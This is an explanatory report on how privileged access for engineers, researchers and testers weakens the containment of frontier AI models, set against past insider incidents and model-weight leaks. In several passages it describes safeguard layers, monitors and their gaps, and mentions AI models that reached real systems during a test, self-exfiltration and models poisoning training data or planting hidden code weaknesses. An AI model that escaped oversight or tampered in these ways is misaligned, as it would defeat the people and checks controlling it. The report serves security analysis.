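# How privileged access for engineers, researchers and testers weakens the containment of frontier AI models

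## What privileged access is and why AI companies grant it

Privileged access is the set of rights over a computer system that its ordinary users do not have. At a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, it includes the rights to copy a model's files, run the model with its filters off, or change its settings while the public is using it. Companies grant these rights because someone has to train the model, repair it, study it and find out how dangerous it is, and much of that work cannot be done with every safeguard switched on. Each grant is therefore an exemption from containment, the measures that limit who has access to a model and what the model can reach.

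Banks and hospitals have used privileged accounts for decades. AI companies have an extra difficulty because the model that their safeguards contain can itself act. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run code, use accounts or browse the web, and it can use its access in ways people did not plan. In the summer of 2026, models running without their usual safeguards for a test got into real computer systems, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

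### The layers around a public model

A customer who types a question into a chatbot reaches the model through several layers of safeguards. The innermost layer is part of the model. During training, the company teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is stored in its weights, the learned numbers that a computer needs to run it. The next layer is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the safety instructions on the company's own chat site improved the handling of harmful requests.

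Companies also use filters. Most are classifiers, separate AI systems that read what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the June 2026 announcement of its previous pair of models, describes one such system. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers in place of Fable 5 and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology or cybersecurity, then a slower model checks the answer against a list of forbidden kinds of help and blocks any match.

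OpenAI also runs an automated monitor over Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes down while it works. The monitor looks for signs that an agent has gone beyond what the user asked, and it can pause or end the conversation. But it runs while the agent is working, and OpenAI concedes that harm can happen before it intervenes. A slower review of stored traffic comes later, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of conversations with its strongest models for this purpose. Limits on accounts and networks form the outermost layer, determining who may sign up, what tools the model has and which machines it can contact.

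According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these layers are meant to stop people from using the model for harm and to stop the model from taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Refusals and filters mostly deal with harmful users, while monitoring and network limits matter more against unauthorised actions by the model.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that is part of the model itself. Filters, monitors, logs and account limits are separate programs on the company's servers, so none of them apply once a person copies the weights to another computer. That person can also remove the refusals by training the model some more.

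### The kinds of privileged access

Reading the weights is the most far-reaching right, since whoever can read them can usually copy them. Infrastructure engineers need it to resume training from a saved version and to load the model onto the machines that serve customers. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need it to examine the weights directly. Neither group is subject to the filters applied to customers' use of the model. Network limits and any monitoring of staff still apply while the weights stay on the company's machines.

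A reduced-safeguard model lacks some of the layers of its public version. The extreme case is a helpful-only model, which the company trains to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones, so it lacks even the innermost layer. Staff who measure dangerous abilities use helpful-only models, as do red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The biology and chemistry experts who probed Mythos 5.1 generally worked with an early helpful-only version. Vetted customers can get models with milder reductions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Because Fable's filters block some legitimate work by life scientists and security professionals, Anthropic opened the more permissive Mythos to approved life scientists, with security professionals to follow.

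Internal endpoints are the addresses to which a company's own programs send requests for a model. They are used for internal deployment, which is the company's use of its models for its own work, often before release. Staff try out unfinished versions there and let agents write company code, and the filters applied to customers would keep interrupting this work. The people with access can include much of the workforce and many contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons filters for roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Feedback work may require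 unfiltered answers, but it is hard to see why it would require turning off these records.

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which testers measure what a model can do. Training uses many similar environments, where the model practises a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. In a hacking test, the model is told to break into something, so refusals and filters have to be removed, and the sandbox's isolation has to prevent harm instead. Evaluation engineers and the teams that build training tasks have the access rights to set up these environments. In practice, they also decide whether the sandbox can connect to the internet.

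Anyone with the right to change a live model's settings can remove safeguards for one account while leaving them in place for another. On-call engineers need this right to withdraw a faulty version, loosen a filter that blocks harmless questions, or respond within hours to a new jailbreak, a trick for getting round the safeguards. The settings include the list of accounts exempt from safeguards. Anthropic counts control over that list, along with its classifiers, among its protections against biological misuse.

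Debugging can expose confidential data. When a server crashes, engineers may study its logs or a memory dump, which is a copy of everything in the machine's memory at that moment. A dump can contain customers' conversations, passwords and pieces of the weights, even though the engineer wasn't looking for them. Reliability engineers have this access, and abuse investigators have a version of it when they read stored conversations. As a safeguard, Anthropic logs every time a person looks at the data in its 30-day store.

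Software also needs access. Programs use their own accounts, called service accounts, to make backups, install new versions or run repeated tests overnight. No person is there to confirm a login or notice that a request looks strange. Although the account is assigned to the program, anyone who can read the program's key can use it, and that may include an AI agent working on the same machine.

Outside testers, such as the research organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, get models with reduced safeguards so that the developer is not the only judge of its own product. Anthropic gives them a version trained against giving harmful answers, a version without that training, or both. The essay *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving testers at least a helpful-only model with no filters, and preferably the ability to train it further. Testers often run the model in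 their own sandboxes, which also lack the developer's network limits. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief by the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends a clearly scoped use policy for any outsider who gets such access.

### What a test behind filters measures

Convenience explains some of these exemptions. Testers have a better reason, because filters interfere with what they are trying to measure. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes dangerous-capability evaluations as tests of what a model could enable somebody, or the model itself, to accomplish. If a classifier blocks a tester's request, the result reflects the classifier rather than what the model can do.

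In their safety policies, AI companies specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient safeguards", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A test with the safeguards on therefore cannot settle whether a model has those abilities.

A model can perform far better when its safeguards are relaxed. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. The same model without the cyber classifiers was Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. OpenAI found a similar gap when it asked Astra to write working demonstrations of software flaws. The model completed 2.4% of tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for defenders. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate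 what someone who stole the weights could do.

Refusals distort scores even when no filter is running. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but when OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer given for safety reasons as a success, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. The same correction raised Astra's scores on the three other tests in the group, but Astra passed two of those thresholds and missed the third either way.

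That correction can't fully replace the exemption, because it gives only an upper limit, which becomes less informative the more a model refuses. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI therefore also ran a helpful-only version on its hardest biology tests. It scored close to the ordinary model, at 0.45 against 0.42 on one test and 0.35 against 0.40 on another, so the exemption added little information there, though OpenAI could hardly have known that beforehand. Helpful-only models are also imperfect for testing, since Anthropic found that its own still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

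*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing models both before and after safeguards are added. The first tests estimate the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access. These estimates are rough because testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do. The later tests show whether the safeguards work. If a company publishes only the later results, readers cannot tell a weak model from a well-guarded one, a point also made in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the paper.

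The need for accurate measurement is a good reason to reduce refusals and filters, because they change a model's answers. It is no general reason to switch off logging, monitoring or isolation. Logging doesn't affect scores, and neither does a closed network unless the task needs the internet. A monitor that halts a run for leaving the bounds of the exercise spoils only a run that had already gone wrong. The practices that Anthropic asked outside cyber testers to adopt in August 2026 follow this division. They combine reduced filters with a sandbox that has no internet access by default and a monitor that can end the exercise.

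### One model, four ways in

The table compares the access that four kinds of user have to the same frontier model. It uses Anthropic's published arrangements in 2026 where these exist and common practice elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Customer | Researcher at the company | Evaluation run | Engineer with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Present | Present, or absent in a helpful-only version | Present or absent, depending on the test | Present, but further training can remove it |
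| Filters | Present | Often off | Off for the ability under test | Absent |
| Monitoring and records | Automated checks, 30 days of stored traffic | Automated review after the fact for most agent use | Live monitor since August 2026; before that, mostly a sample reviewed afterwards | Only the monitoring of staff and machines |
| Network and account limits | Customer account, tools that the product offers | Staff account, internal network | Sandbox, with no internet access by default | Staff account, machines that block outgoing traffic by default |

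How much engineers' access weakens containment depends on how closely the company monitors its own staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, highlights Anthropic's admission that its after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

### Insiders and the rules that limit them

CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. A malicious insider sets out to do harm, and CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* gives personal gain and grievance as the usual motives. A careless insider makes a mistake, such as leaving a key in public code. A compromised insider is someone whose account another person is using, often without the insider's knowledge. A security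 executive quoted in Security Magazine (Alger, 2026) adds people acting under coercion.

Rex Booth, the security chief of the software firm SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses a valid login, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Booth would also count machine accounts and AI agents as insiders. A company that cannot tell what a user intends has to limit what every account can do.

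The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access that the task needs. Standing access, which is always on, fits this rule badly. If an engineer loads model weights twice a year but can read them every day, a thief who takes over the account can read them even on days when the engineer doesn't need them. The alternative is to grant access for one job and withdraw it afterwards.

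The most sensitive steps require approval from two people. The Frontier Model Forum calls this quorum-based access and defines it as requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on a critical task. A bribed employee then can't complete the task alone, and the second person may catch an honest error. Two-person approval works less well when the second person approves by habit.

Companies keep emergency access so that an engineer can skip the normal approvals during an outage or an attack, when there may not be time to wait for them. A sound version raises an alarm when someone uses it, expires quickly and leads to a review. Without those conditions, it is effectively standing access.

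### Theft, misuse, tampering and escape

Each exemption makes different kinds of harm possible. Theft means copying something valuable, above all the model's weights. Permission to read the weights directly increases the risk of theft, as does access to memory dumps and service accounts. Filters are irrelevant to theft because the thief doesn't need to query the model.

Misuse means getting harmful help from a model that stays where it is. Access to helpful-only models and unfiltered endpoints matters most for misuse, and securing the weights offers no protection against it. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report named both exploiting exemptions for trusted users and stealing weights among the ways a malicious person might obtain sustained help.

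Tampering changes the model or the systems around it. An engineer who can edit live settings could quietly exempt an account from safeguards, and someone with access to training data could teach the model a hidden behaviour. A misaligned model could also tamper. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, reproduces Anthropic's list of ways such a model might cause catastrophe, which includes planting hidden weaknesses in code and poisoning the training data of later models.

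A model escapes when it gets beyond the environment that people set for it or keeps running where nobody is supervising it. Anthropic's list includes both a model that copies itself out and one that runs unnoticed on the company's own machines. Sandboxes and agents with staff-like access matter far more to escape than permission to read a log does. The categories can overlap, since a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be both escaping and committing theft. In the cases that Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, the models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because someone had left internet access on by mistake.

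## Before 2023: what insider research and older computing incidents showed

Researchers and official inquiries have recorded what went wrong when banks, government agencies and software companies exempted some staff from ordinary controls. This section also includes some incidents from 2023 and early 2024 because they involved email, support desks and login systems rather than AI models.

### What the CERT studies found

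CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began studying insider cases with the US Secret Service in 2001. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005) examined 49 acts of computer sabotage at American infrastructure organisations between 1996 and 2002. The typical saboteur was a current or former technical employee with a grudge, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. When they joined the organisation, 57% of the saboteurs received system administrator rights and another 33% received other privileged access.

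Yet only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. In 26% of cases, the person had left and the employer had never switched off their access. In the other 31%, the employer had switched it off, but the saboteur got in anyway. A third of all the saboteurs used somebody else's username and password, and others used shared administrator accounts. Keeney and colleagues had information about shared passwords in 26 cases, and in 65% of those the organisation had not changed them when the person left. One firm immediately disabled a dismissed administrator's own account but overlooked his remote connection and the main administrator password. He put the system out of action for three days.

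People who weren't security staff, including customers and supervisors, detected 71% of the incidents, usually because data looked wrong or a system had stopped working. Logs were more useful after detection, when they helped identify the culprit in 70% of cases.

Fraud looked quite different. A presentation by Carnegie Mellon University (2006) classified 116 insider cases as sabotage (54), fraud (44) or intellectual property theft (40), with some cases in more than one group. The typical fraudster was a current employee in a non-technical job who wanted money. They used their own login and ordinary commands during working hours, so closing old accounts would not stop them.

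By 2021 the collection had grown to more than 3,000 incidents, according to the seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). It had also expanded to include espionage, workplace violence and accidents. Email was the most common way to take data out, with 141 incidents, and paper still accounted for 80.

All these figures describe known cases. Keeney and colleagues found theirs in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they warned that victims may not disclose such incidents. The later collection contains only cases in which someone was convicted or found liable, so it omits insiders who were never caught and most cases in which an outsider stole an employee's account. Missing the stolen accounts matters here because outsiders carried out four of the five incidents described below.

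### Why organisations trust their own staff too far

The CERT figures show which gaps insiders used but not why capable organisations left them open. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) looks for the reasons in cases from nuclear security and comparable failures at banks, armies and intelligence agencies. An insider committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

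Their main explanation is that managers overestimate their staff's loyalty. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal and plan accordingly. Intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations regard their staff as a carefully screened elite, and managers keep praising their loyalty to maintain morale. Eventually the managers come to believe that only other organisations have an insider problem. Background checks strengthen this belief, though they can't predict what someone will do years later. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years.

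Even when there are warning signs, people may have little reason to report them. Major Nidal Hasan voiced violent views to colleagues for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, a US Army base, in 2009. Removing him would have been slow and awkward, and officers at his previous post knew he would soon leave. Bunn and Sagan also quote a finding that 97% of the saboteurs in one set of cases had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand. In the 2005 CERT study, a smaller share of saboteurs, 80%, had drawn attention, nearly always at work.

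One of Bunn and Sagan's examples closely resembles the exemptions that AI companies grant. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass two radiation detectors on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday the staff switched off the American detector, which was the more sensitive, because a neighbouring building processed medical isotopes that day and released enough radiation to set it off. The reason was sensible, but every employee knew when the detector would be off and could have timed a theft accordingly.

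Two-person control can fail as well. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers together could open, and in 2004 thieves stole £26 million from it by kidnapping the managers' families. Security tests can also be misleading. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, the guard contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding" and the force earned $2.2 million in bonuses.

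Bunn and Sagan chose these stories because they ended badly, so they can't show how often trust is misplaced. Bunn and Sagan call serious insider problems relatively rare. They advise testing protections as realistically as possible and watching most closely the people who know those protections best.

### Snowden's administrator rights and Twitter's staff tool

Edward Snowden worked as a contractor for the US National Security Agency, where system administrators maintained the networks and moved files between them. This work gave them access to documents they had no need to read. Snowden copied a large number of secret documents, and newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. Misuse is hard to spot when an administrator's job is to handle everyone's files, and the agency learned of the copying from the disclosures rather than from an alarm. Keith Alexander, then its director, announced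 a two-person rule for administrators and planned to cut their number by about 90%, largely by automating their work.

Twitter gave its support staff internal tools that could change account settings, so they could help users who had lost control of their accounts. On July 15, 2020, callers posing as IT staff tricked employees into giving up their logins for these tools (Fox Business, *Twitter hackers trick employees by posing as IT workers, NY probe finds*). A user's own password was no protection, because the tools worked from Twitter's side. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and was surprised by how easily the hackers had reached tools that let them take over any user's account (Law Street Media, *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Releases Report On High-Profile Twitter Hack*).

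The Twitter hackers took over accounts belonging to celebrities and cryptocurrency firms and publicly promised to double any bitcoin that followers sent. They collected more than $118,000, and for several hours Twitter seemed unable to stop them.

Twitter afterwards restricted staff access to the tools. The regulator's criticism extended beyond the employees who had answered the phone to a lack of leadership and a failure to adapt to mass remote working, according to the law firm Hinshaw's summary, *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020). *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, explains that the regulator also wanted the law to treat large social media companies as "systemically important" and regulate them accordingly.

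### Okta's support system

Okta sells login services to thousands of businesses. When a customer had a problem, Okta's support engineers could ask for a recording of the customer's browser traffic to help diagnose it. Such a recording may include session tokens, codes showing that a user has already logged in. Anyone who holds a valid token can often continue the session without a password.

In October 2023 Okta's security chief disclosed in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) that an intruder had been reading these files. He stressed that the incident had not affected the production service, which was separate from the support system. But some tokens in the support files still worked on the production service, so the separation did not protect all of Okta's customers. The intruder had access to files from 134 customers between September 28 and October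 17 and hijacked the sessions of five, according to SecurityWeek's *Okta Hack Blamed on Employee Using Personal Google Account on Company Laptop*.

The intruder had used a service account with permission to view and update support cases. Okta found that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and it thought the service account's password had most likely leaked that way. Customers reported suspicious activity before Okta found the source. The intruder had access for at least two weeks before the company fully contained the breach, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Okta then disabled the account and blocked personal Google profiles in browsers on its work laptops.

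### Microsoft's old test account

Engineers use test systems to try things out without endangering real ones. Since a test system is supposed to hold nothing valuable, its owners may not protect it well. In late November 2023, a Russian state hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into an old Microsoft test environment through an account that needed only a password. Microsoft (2024) disclosed the breach the following January.

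Microsoft's test environment was not fully separate from its corporate systems, because an old test application had elevated access to them, according to the company's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The hackers used that access to read the email of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal teams.

Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, more than a month after it began, and traced it through records of mailbox access. Microsoft said its current rules would require a second login step if a team set up the same environment today, but evidently nobody had applied those rules to the existing one. The company promised to bring its old systems up to current standards even where this disrupted its business. At first it reported no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code, but it later said they had, as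 ITPro reported in *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

### The stolen signing key

A login service uses a secret number, called a signing key, to mark its tokens as genuine. Anyone who obtains the key can make tokens that other systems will accept. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used one of Microsoft's keys to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major computer incidents.

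Passwords and second login steps offered no protection, because a mail system treats a valid token as proof that the user has already passed them. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business email too.

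Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) traced the theft of the key to debugging. The signing system ran on an isolated network. When it crashed in April 2021, it produced a crash dump, a snapshot of its memory for engineers to study. Software should have removed the key from this file but failed to. Staff then moved the file to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, and the hackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation because it no longer had logs that could confirm the theft.

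On March 12, 2024, Microsoft published a correction saying it had never found a crash dump containing the key. Its September account had also described moving crash dumps out of the isolated network as standard practice, but Microsoft now said only that its rules at the time had not prohibited this. It still thought it likely that staff mistakes had let the key out of the secure network and that the hackers had found it in a debugging environment.

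The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The company's investigators pursued 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider, and found no evidence of a malicious insider. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its September account was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only after the Board asked about it repeatedly.

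The hackers may have got the key from the crash dump, but it would be wrong to cite this as proven harm from debugging access. The evidence that Microsoft neglected the key is much stronger. However the hackers got it, they could not have used it in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert that its security staff had written to detect unusual mailbox access, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. They contacted Microsoft on June 16, 2023. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department, another victim, didn't have that licence, so it couldn't use the log to see what the hackers had already done.

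Microsoft cancelled the key in late June. It then updated its software to check automatically which accounts a key is valid for, improved its scanning for misplaced keys and gave more customers access to detailed logs. It now prohibits staff from removing crash dumps from the production network. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen the company make a significant effort to clean up old technology.

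### How far the pattern carries over to AI companies

All five cases involved standing access. Snowden's access rights, the Twitter logins, Okta's service account, Microsoft's test application and the signing key could all be used at any time, like an engineer's permanent right to read model weights.

Shared accounts play a smaller part in these incidents than in the CERT cases. The closest example is Okta's service account. Shared accounts may matter more at AI companies, where training runs and tests can continue unattended for days. Forgotten systems were central to both Microsoft cases. AI companies have had less time to accumulate such systems than Microsoft, which designed its consumer login system more than 20 years ago. But AI companies release new models every few months, and each release can leave behind old test environments and access keys.

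Microsoft could not say how it lost the signing key because records were missing, whereas good records revealed the intrusion through the test account. An exemption can also create gaps in the records. A setting for Anthropic's contractors turned off the recording of suspicious exchanges along with the filters.

A minor incident from 2023 shows that AI work is open to the same ordinary mistakes. While contributing to open-source AI models, a Microsoft employee posted a link in a public code repository. The link contained a token that gave far more access to an internal storage account than it should have, as Microsoft (2023) acknowledged after the security firm Wiz reported it. Using the link didn't require attacking a model or getting round a filter. AI companies also tend to have highly selected staff with a strong sense of mission, and Bunn and Sagan found that managers in such organisations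 are slow to suspect their own people.

The older cases are a poorer guide to detection and recovery. Most of the saboteurs in the CERT study were detected because they broke something, whereas a thief who copies model weights leaves the original working normally. Microsoft could cancel its stolen key, which soon ended the hackers' access, but a company cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights. However, a frontier model's weights are enormous files, so limits on outgoing traffic are more likely to stop their theft than the theft of a key a few lines long.

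AI companies' test systems differ from older ones in a more basic way, because a company that tests a model's hacking ability puts a capable attacker inside the test environment from the start. Microsoft's forgotten test environment did no harm until an outsider found it.

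## 2023 and 2024: leaks and thefts make model weights the thing to guard

The first AI model to leak from a major technology company became public in March 2023. Meta was already giving the files to outside researchers, so nobody had to break into the company to get them. Within a year, a model from the French company Mistral leaked in much the same way. By then a hacker had also read internal discussions at OpenAI, and a Google engineer had copied designs for the computers that train AI models.

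### Leaks through approved users

Meta announced LLaMA (later spelled Llama), a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. Few researchers could afford to train or run large models. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), this made it harder to find out why such models produce bias, toxic text and falsehoods. Meta therefore let academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories apply for copies. It decided each application separately and licensed the models only for noncommercial use.

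Meta let approved applicants download the weights, which was the most far-reaching kind of access. These people did not work for Meta and would use the model on computers Meta could not monitor.

On March 3, 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA, somebody posted a download link on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link used BitTorrent, which has downloaders share the file with one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended its release policy. It also sent a takedown notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site where a user had posted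 a copy.

Meta lost control over who could use LLaMA, a model that already had few safeguards. In a June 2023 letter (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping with crime. ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, but LLaMA wrote one. The senators' examples of how people had actually used LLaMA were milder, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder.

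The senators asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered letting them use the model remotely or in a sandbox that Meta provided. Either arrangement could have kept the weights in Meta's hands, but the senators accepted that full access allows research that is harder to do on closed systems. They were sceptical about the word "leak", because Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success. Meta later released other Llama models openly, so this leak probably did it little harm. But a similar approval process would give little protection to a company that wants to keep its weights private, since Meta's failed within about a week.

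Mistral's leak came through a customer. The company had retrained Meta's Llama 2 so it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted the model's files on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, under the name miqu-1-70b. After days of speculation, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported. Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly".

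The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were made less precise so that it could run on cheaper machines. It still equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most of the early user tests described in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, and in one test only GPT-4 did better. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model and trace a leak afterwards but doesn't prevent one.

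Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. This was a reasonable response to the loss of an old model when a better one was coming, but it would be much less reasonable if the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

### OpenAI's staff forum and Google's designs

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's newest technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from two anonymous sources in a New York Times article, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI said that the hacker had not accessed source code or customer data, according to SecurityWeek's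 *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or the public, which found out in July 2024. The executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

The executives' first reason makes sense if security is mainly meant to protect customers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, was more worried about the company's own secrets. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing them. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal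 politically motivated. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Linwei Ding already had permission to read the secrets he was accused of taking from Google. The company hired him in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres and gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with copying more than 500 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

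Prosecutors alleged that during that year a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and that he spent about five months in China, where he took part in meetings to raise money for the start-up. He then founded his own company. In December 2023 he allegedly let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be working there while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. It deliberated for only three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). By then the evidence covered more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding's files could have helped somebody build a machine for training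 models, but the list of stolen secrets in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* does not include model weights.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese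 startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

The US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October, while his appeal was pending, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities.

The Next Web credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft, but by then Ding had already taken the material. Unlike most of the saboteurs in the 2005 CERT study, he used access that his employer still wanted him to have.

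No thief took weights from a developer's own servers in any of these four cases. Two developers lost weights they had sent to outsiders, and the other two lost information about how they built their systems. The case for guarding weights against theft from inside a company therefore rested mostly on their value to a thief and on how thieves had stolen other things.

### RAND's case for guarding weights

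The research organisation RAND argued for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Citing Llama and Mistral, it said that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

RAND focused on weights because they combine most of what makes a model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense.

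Weights are also easier to protect than the ideas behind them, partly because they can take up terabytes of storage. Many people at a company use a model, but most of them don't need to read its weights.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) raised the objection that a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, agreed that this matters in economic competition between countries, though he thought a thief might still gain years. He was more worried about misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

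In 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, according to The Star. That claim would be harder to make about a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, and divided them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways of getting at data or isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and exploiting people through methods such as bribery and extortion. RAND found public evidence that attackers had used most of the 38. It included a few others because several experts vouched for non-public cases, or because most of the experts who commented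 thought the method was likely to emerge.

Careless exemptions can leave behind two of the vectors: less secure extra copies of sensitive data and less secure alternative ways to log in. Microsoft's old test account is an example of the second.

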